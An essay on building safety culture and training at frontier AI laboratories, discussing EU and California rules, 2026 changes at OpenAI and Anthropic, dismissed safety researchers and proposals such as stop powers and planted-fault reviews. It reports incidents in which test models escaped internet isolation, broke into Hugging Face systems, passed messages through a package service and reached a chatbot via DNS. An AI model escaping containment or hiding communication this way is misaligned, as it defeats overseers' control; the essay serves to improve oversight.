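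Methods that build safety culture in factories may not work as well in a frontier AI laboratory. A factory supervisor can see whether someone is wearing earplugs, but a research manager may not be able to tell a careful model evaluation from a careless one. Minor factory injuries are also frequent enough to show whether safety is improving, while the accidents that AI laboratories fear most are rare.

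### The European code and California's SB 53

Two sets of rules now affect how frontier laboratories treat their staff. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

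Measure 8.3 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) commits companies that sign its safety chapter to promoting a "healthy risk culture". Among the code's indicators of such a culture, the think tank CSET cites regularly telling employees about the whistleblower policy and letting them challenge decisions. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, also cites incentives against excessive risk-taking, enough independence for staff to assess risks without bias, and internal reporting channels that people use and managers respond to. Another indicator is an anonymous survey in which staff say they feel comfortable raising concerns, which is similar to a safety climate survey.

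An inspector could check some of these things by asking for the survey results and a list of what happened to each report. A company's published promises are much weaker evidence. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared an earlier draft of the code with the leading companies' public documents. This method can find commitments but can't show whether an engineer would dare to use a reporting channel.

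OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the European code and the Californian law. It has sections on assessing risk, security, incidents and responsibility, but none on risk culture. It mentions regular staff training as a protection against employees who might steal or leak secrets. OpenAI may also train people on release decisions without describing it there, and the document is only a summary of what it gives European regulators. But outsiders can't judge undisclosed training, and no frontier laboratory seems to have published an evaluation of how its training affects releases.

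California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the law or a serious danger from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep those who use it informed.

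This protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who finds a problem may have to rely on other laws. It applies to reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company who can act on them, but not to reports made to outside research groups. That gap matters because laboratories increasingly ask such groups to examine their models.

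### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed in 2026

OpenAI tightened its rules after a serious failure. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, its models escaped the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In November the company published OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes in detail. A model goes through three stages:

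- In research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in an isolated environment without internet access.
- In internal deployment, employees use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code.
- In external deployment, customers and the public can use it.

The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage. Giving a model to employees is already a release, and OpenAI treats it as a large change in risk because the model's actions can then directly affect the company's own systems. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust the model to do what its developers intend. After research, it relies more on the model's own behaviour.

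OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, which are organised arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

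Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, but senior leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since begun to rewrite its safety rules and that it halted its largest planned training run of this type.

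Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei presents such steps as voluntary moves towards a law that would require risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators and limits on the speed of development.

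Employees probably learn more about a company's priorities from a costly delay than from a compulsory training module. But this delay came from the chief executive, so it doesn't show whether an ordinary engineer could have delayed anything. It is also easy to reverse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public.

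A good culture also can't make up for missing knowledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If nobody knows how to make a certain kind of model safe, a careful engineer can at most recognise this and refuse to continue.

### Criticism from staff

In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak's job included talking to METR, a non-profit group that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July incident. He said he was told that he was fired for how he had communicated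 with the group.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni tell OpenAI's oversight bodies that they followed the company's working norms, which were changing during an unprecedented investigation. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping it possible to monitor models, and says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang, who had access to an executive's email for recruiting, opened a sensitive message by accident and says she reported it within minutes.

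Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, but the effect on the remaining staff doesn't depend entirely on that. The three say their former colleagues are now afraid because they can't tell which conduct will get them dismissed. That could happen even if OpenAI had good reasons that it can't publish. The three aren't neutral witnesses, since OpenAI had just fired them, but an anonymous climate survey from before and after the dismissals could show whether they are right. In October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026).

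Another OpenAI employee, David Robinson, resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, criticised the way the company learns from mistakes. He argued that releasing models and fixing problems as they appear guarantees periodic failures, and that these failures grow as models become more capable.

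OpenAI draws the opposite lesson. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a few of its employees tried a model built for long tasks and saw failures that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience supported gradual release. Both views can be correct. A limited trial can find faults that tests miss, but it is safe only if the worst fault it could reveal is small, which a review has to judge before the trial starts.

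Staff at Anthropic as well as OpenAI accuse management of putting the race ahead of safety, according to an Axios report relayed by The New Voice of Ukraine in *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026). Unhappy employees are more likely to talk to journalists, so such reports can't show how widespread this view is. A petition for a slower pace had more signatures, including 394 from OpenAI, according to Korbak and colleagues.

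Anthropic and OpenAI have both invited outside assessors in. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who get access similar to that of employees. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors and set out rules for talking to employees, settling disputes and publishing results. Korbak and colleagues had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, and the announcement partly answers that fear. But the laboratories choose their own assessors, as New York's employers do, and can presumably end the arrangement.

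### Whom to train when AI writes most of the code

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review that work. A course on writing safer code would therefore affect only a small part of what the company ships.

Suppose a laboratory makes 1,000 code changes a month, of which AI agents write 900 and people write 100. In each group, 2% of changes have a serious flaw, for 20 in total. Human reviewers catch a quarter of them, so 15 ship. A course that halves the rate of flaws in code written by people prevents one flaw, and about 14 still ship. A course that teaches reviewers to catch half of all flaws reduces the number that ship to 10.

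Training should cover not just reviewers but also the people who write the agents' standing instructions, decide which systems the agents may use, and choose the automated tests their work must pass. A mistake or improvement by one of these people can affect every change the agents make. OpenAI also expects employees who use its coding agent to run a tool that assesses risky actions and sends them back to the user for approval. If employees receive too many requests, they will probably approve them without reading them, so the company should train employees to make these judgements and also reduce how many they face.

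### Start with a list of decisions

A laboratory that wants training to change its releases should begin by listing the decisions that affect them and the people who make each one. The list should start well before the launch date, as these events at OpenAI show:

| Decision | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Which internal services can a model reach during a test? | In July, agents left each other messages in a service meant for software packages, and reached the internet through it. |
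| When should someone stop a training job? | In September, an agent got questions out to a chatbot on the internet. A person began checking within about 18 minutes, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. |
| Can employees start using a model? | Tests missed failures that appeared only when employees gave a model long tasks. |
| Should the public hear about an incident? | Any employee can now propose publication, and the Safety Advisory Group decides if people disagree. |

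The first decision was to connect the package service to the test environment. Whoever made it was probably just trying to make it possible to install software, and may not have seen it as a safety decision. A course for the "safety team" would not have reached that person.

No experiment has tested whether making such a list improves releases. The case for making one rests on incidents like these and on the need to know who the right people are before training them. The list has failed if investigators trace an incident to a decision that isn't on it, or to one that several people each thought was someone else's responsibility.

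### Practise on realistic cases before a real review

The people on the list should then practise the decisions they will soon have to make. OpenAI's model for long tasks would make a good exercise. The trainer gives each group the test results that were available before employees got access, and asks what else they would want to know. An engineer might notice that every test was short, while the model would work for much longer in real use. The trainer reveals what went wrong only after the groups have answered.

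Trainers can also use safety cases as exercises. A group might get the claim that a model can't reach the internet during training, along with a description of the isolation and a list of failed escape attempts, and have to find a route that nobody tested. In September the route was DNS, the system that matches internet names with addresses. The trainer should include some cases in which the model was fine, because people will learn to object to everything if they know that every exercise ends in disaster.

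The reviews of occupational training give fairly good evidence that training changes behaviour, and weaker evidence that practice works better than lectures. There is no evidence yet that training makes AI releases safer. If people solve the familiar cases but miss the same fault in a system they haven't seen, they have only learned the answers to those cases.

Practice should also come shortly before a release gate, and OpenAI's stages provide natural times for it. A team could practise for an hour in the week before its model's review, and the laboratory could require people to pass a practice review before they can approve a release. The evidence for this timing is indirect. Prompts during the work seem to have changed what developers shipped, while yearly phishing training had no measurable effect. If teams finish the practice and then submit the same documents as before, the gate probably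 doesn't require anything they practised.

### Give named people the power to stop

OpenAI can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞, but that helps only if someone gives the order. In the September incident, the monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes. If staff spent most of the following hours deciding what to do, a faster switch would have made little difference. Each shift should have a named person who can stop a job without asking anyone, and restarting it should require more people than stopping it.

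That person needs a rule for acting under uncertainty. If a pause costs *C* and would prevent a breach costing *H*, it is worthwhile when the chance of a breach is greater than

*C* / *H*.

Suppose pausing a job costs $1 million and a breach costs $50 million. An engineer should then stop the job if she thinks the chance of a breach is above 2%. If she stops jobs whenever she sees a 5% chance, about 19 of every 20 stops will be unnecessary, but she will still have been right to make them. A laboratory that judges her by how often she finds a real breach will teach her to wait for stronger evidence before stopping a job.

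Someone should also have the power to block the release of a finished model. A reviewer who can only advise may be enough while leaders agree with the advice, but the laboratory should at least record each time leaders reject it, give the reason in writing and tell the board. The interviews with engineers and ethics staff support giving reviewers the power to block, and Google's security reviewers show that it can work for a narrow technical rule, but no experiment has tested whether it improves AI products.

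If nobody has used the power to stop a job for a year, despite several incidents, that power probably exists only on paper. It is also a bad sign if people who stopped a job later miss out on promotion.

### Give managers feedback

Of these steps, changing behaviour through managers has the best evidence, because Zohar and Polachek randomly assigned supervisors to receive feedback and the auditors didn't know who had received it. However, the evidence comes from only 28 groups in a different kind of workplace.

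A laboratory could copy the method closely. Each week, someone outside the team asks a few engineers about their latest conversation with their manager about the project, and records whether the manager mentioned the deadline, a safety problem or both. Imagine that after two months one manager has 40 reports, of which 36 mention the deadline and 4 mention a safety problem, while other managers average 14 mentions of a safety problem per 40 reports. The manager sees these figures in a short private session, and the manager's director sees them too, as in Zohar's first experiment. Small teams would need to combine several weeks' answers so that the manager can't guess who gave them.

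A manager trained only to talk about safety can ask "any safety concerns?" at the end of every meeting and still refuse every delay. If the feedback scores rise but no launch date ever moves for a safety reason, the laboratory should check what happened to the concerns people raised. Directors need the same training, because a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date has a strong reason to return to old habits.

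### Protect people who report

Practice at finding faults does little good if engineers are afraid to report them. A laboratory can reduce that fear by writing down exactly what employees may share with outside evaluators, whom to ask when in doubt, and what happens after an honest mistake. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for such rules. The rules would also help the company, because employees who broke them could no longer say they were unclear.

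Reports should also reach someone who had no part in the decision. OpenAI lets any employee propose an incident for publication, but the group that settles disagreements is made up of company leaders and also advises on releases. A member of an outside body could join the group for these cases.

The evidence for protecting people who report problems comes from the law, interviews and individual disputes. No trial has compared laboratories with and without such protection. The number of reports is hard to interpret, since a rise can mean more faults or less fear. It is easier to interpret a complete lack of reports at a company with known incidents, or a pattern of people leaving soon after they report something. The laboratory could compare the pay, promotions and departures of people who reported a problem with those of similar colleagues over time.

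### Test the training with planted faults

Serious accidents are too rare to show within a year or two whether efforts to build a safety culture are working. A laboratory can find out sooner by planting faults in practice reviews and counting how many of them the reviewers find. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays.

The laboratory copies the files from past release reviews and puts one serious fault into each copy. One copy might report test results for an earlier version of the model. In another, the monitoring might leave out a tool that the model can use. The copies must stay separate from live releases so that no planted fault can ship. The laboratory then randomly assigns half of its reviewers to take the training now and half to take it later, and gives both halves the same files.

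Suppose untrained reviewers find 50% of the faults and the laboratory hopes for 65%. The sample-size formula used earlier for releases gives about 167 faulty files per group. Each reviewer would get five of them. With a correlation of 0.1 between one person's results, the same adjustment as for releases from one team raises this to

167 × (1 + 4 × 0.1) ≈ 234

faulty files per group, which takes 47 reviewers, or 94 for both groups. A laboratory with fewer people could look for a larger effect. A rise from 50% to 75% needs only 16 reviewers per group under the same assumptions.

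A reviewer who rejected everything would find every planted fault, so each person should also get five fault-free files. Ten files at half an hour each would take the 94 reviewers 470 hours. Including the fault-free files may change the conclusion about whether the training helps. Suppose training raises the share of faults found from 50% to 65% but also raises the share of fault-free files rejected from 10% to 40%. If 10 in every 100 real releases have a serious fault, the laboratory would catch one or two more of them and needlessly delay 27 more sound releases.

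Reviewers should use whatever AI tools they normally use. If a tool alone finds nearly all the planted faults, the training should concentrate on the faults it misses. Reviewers will behave more naturally if they don't know which files are practice, so the laboratory could mix practice files into ordinary work. It would first need to tell reviewers that it will do this at some point, and make sure that no real decision depends on a practice file.

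Markers who don't know who took the training should record, for every file, whether the reviewer noticed the fault, explained it correctly and refused approval. In a random half of the reviews, someone playing a senior manager could mention that the launch is tomorrow. If trained reviewers notice more faults but give in to the manager as often as before, another course on finding faults won't help them. The laboratory should then ask them, in confidence, what they expected to happen if they had refused.
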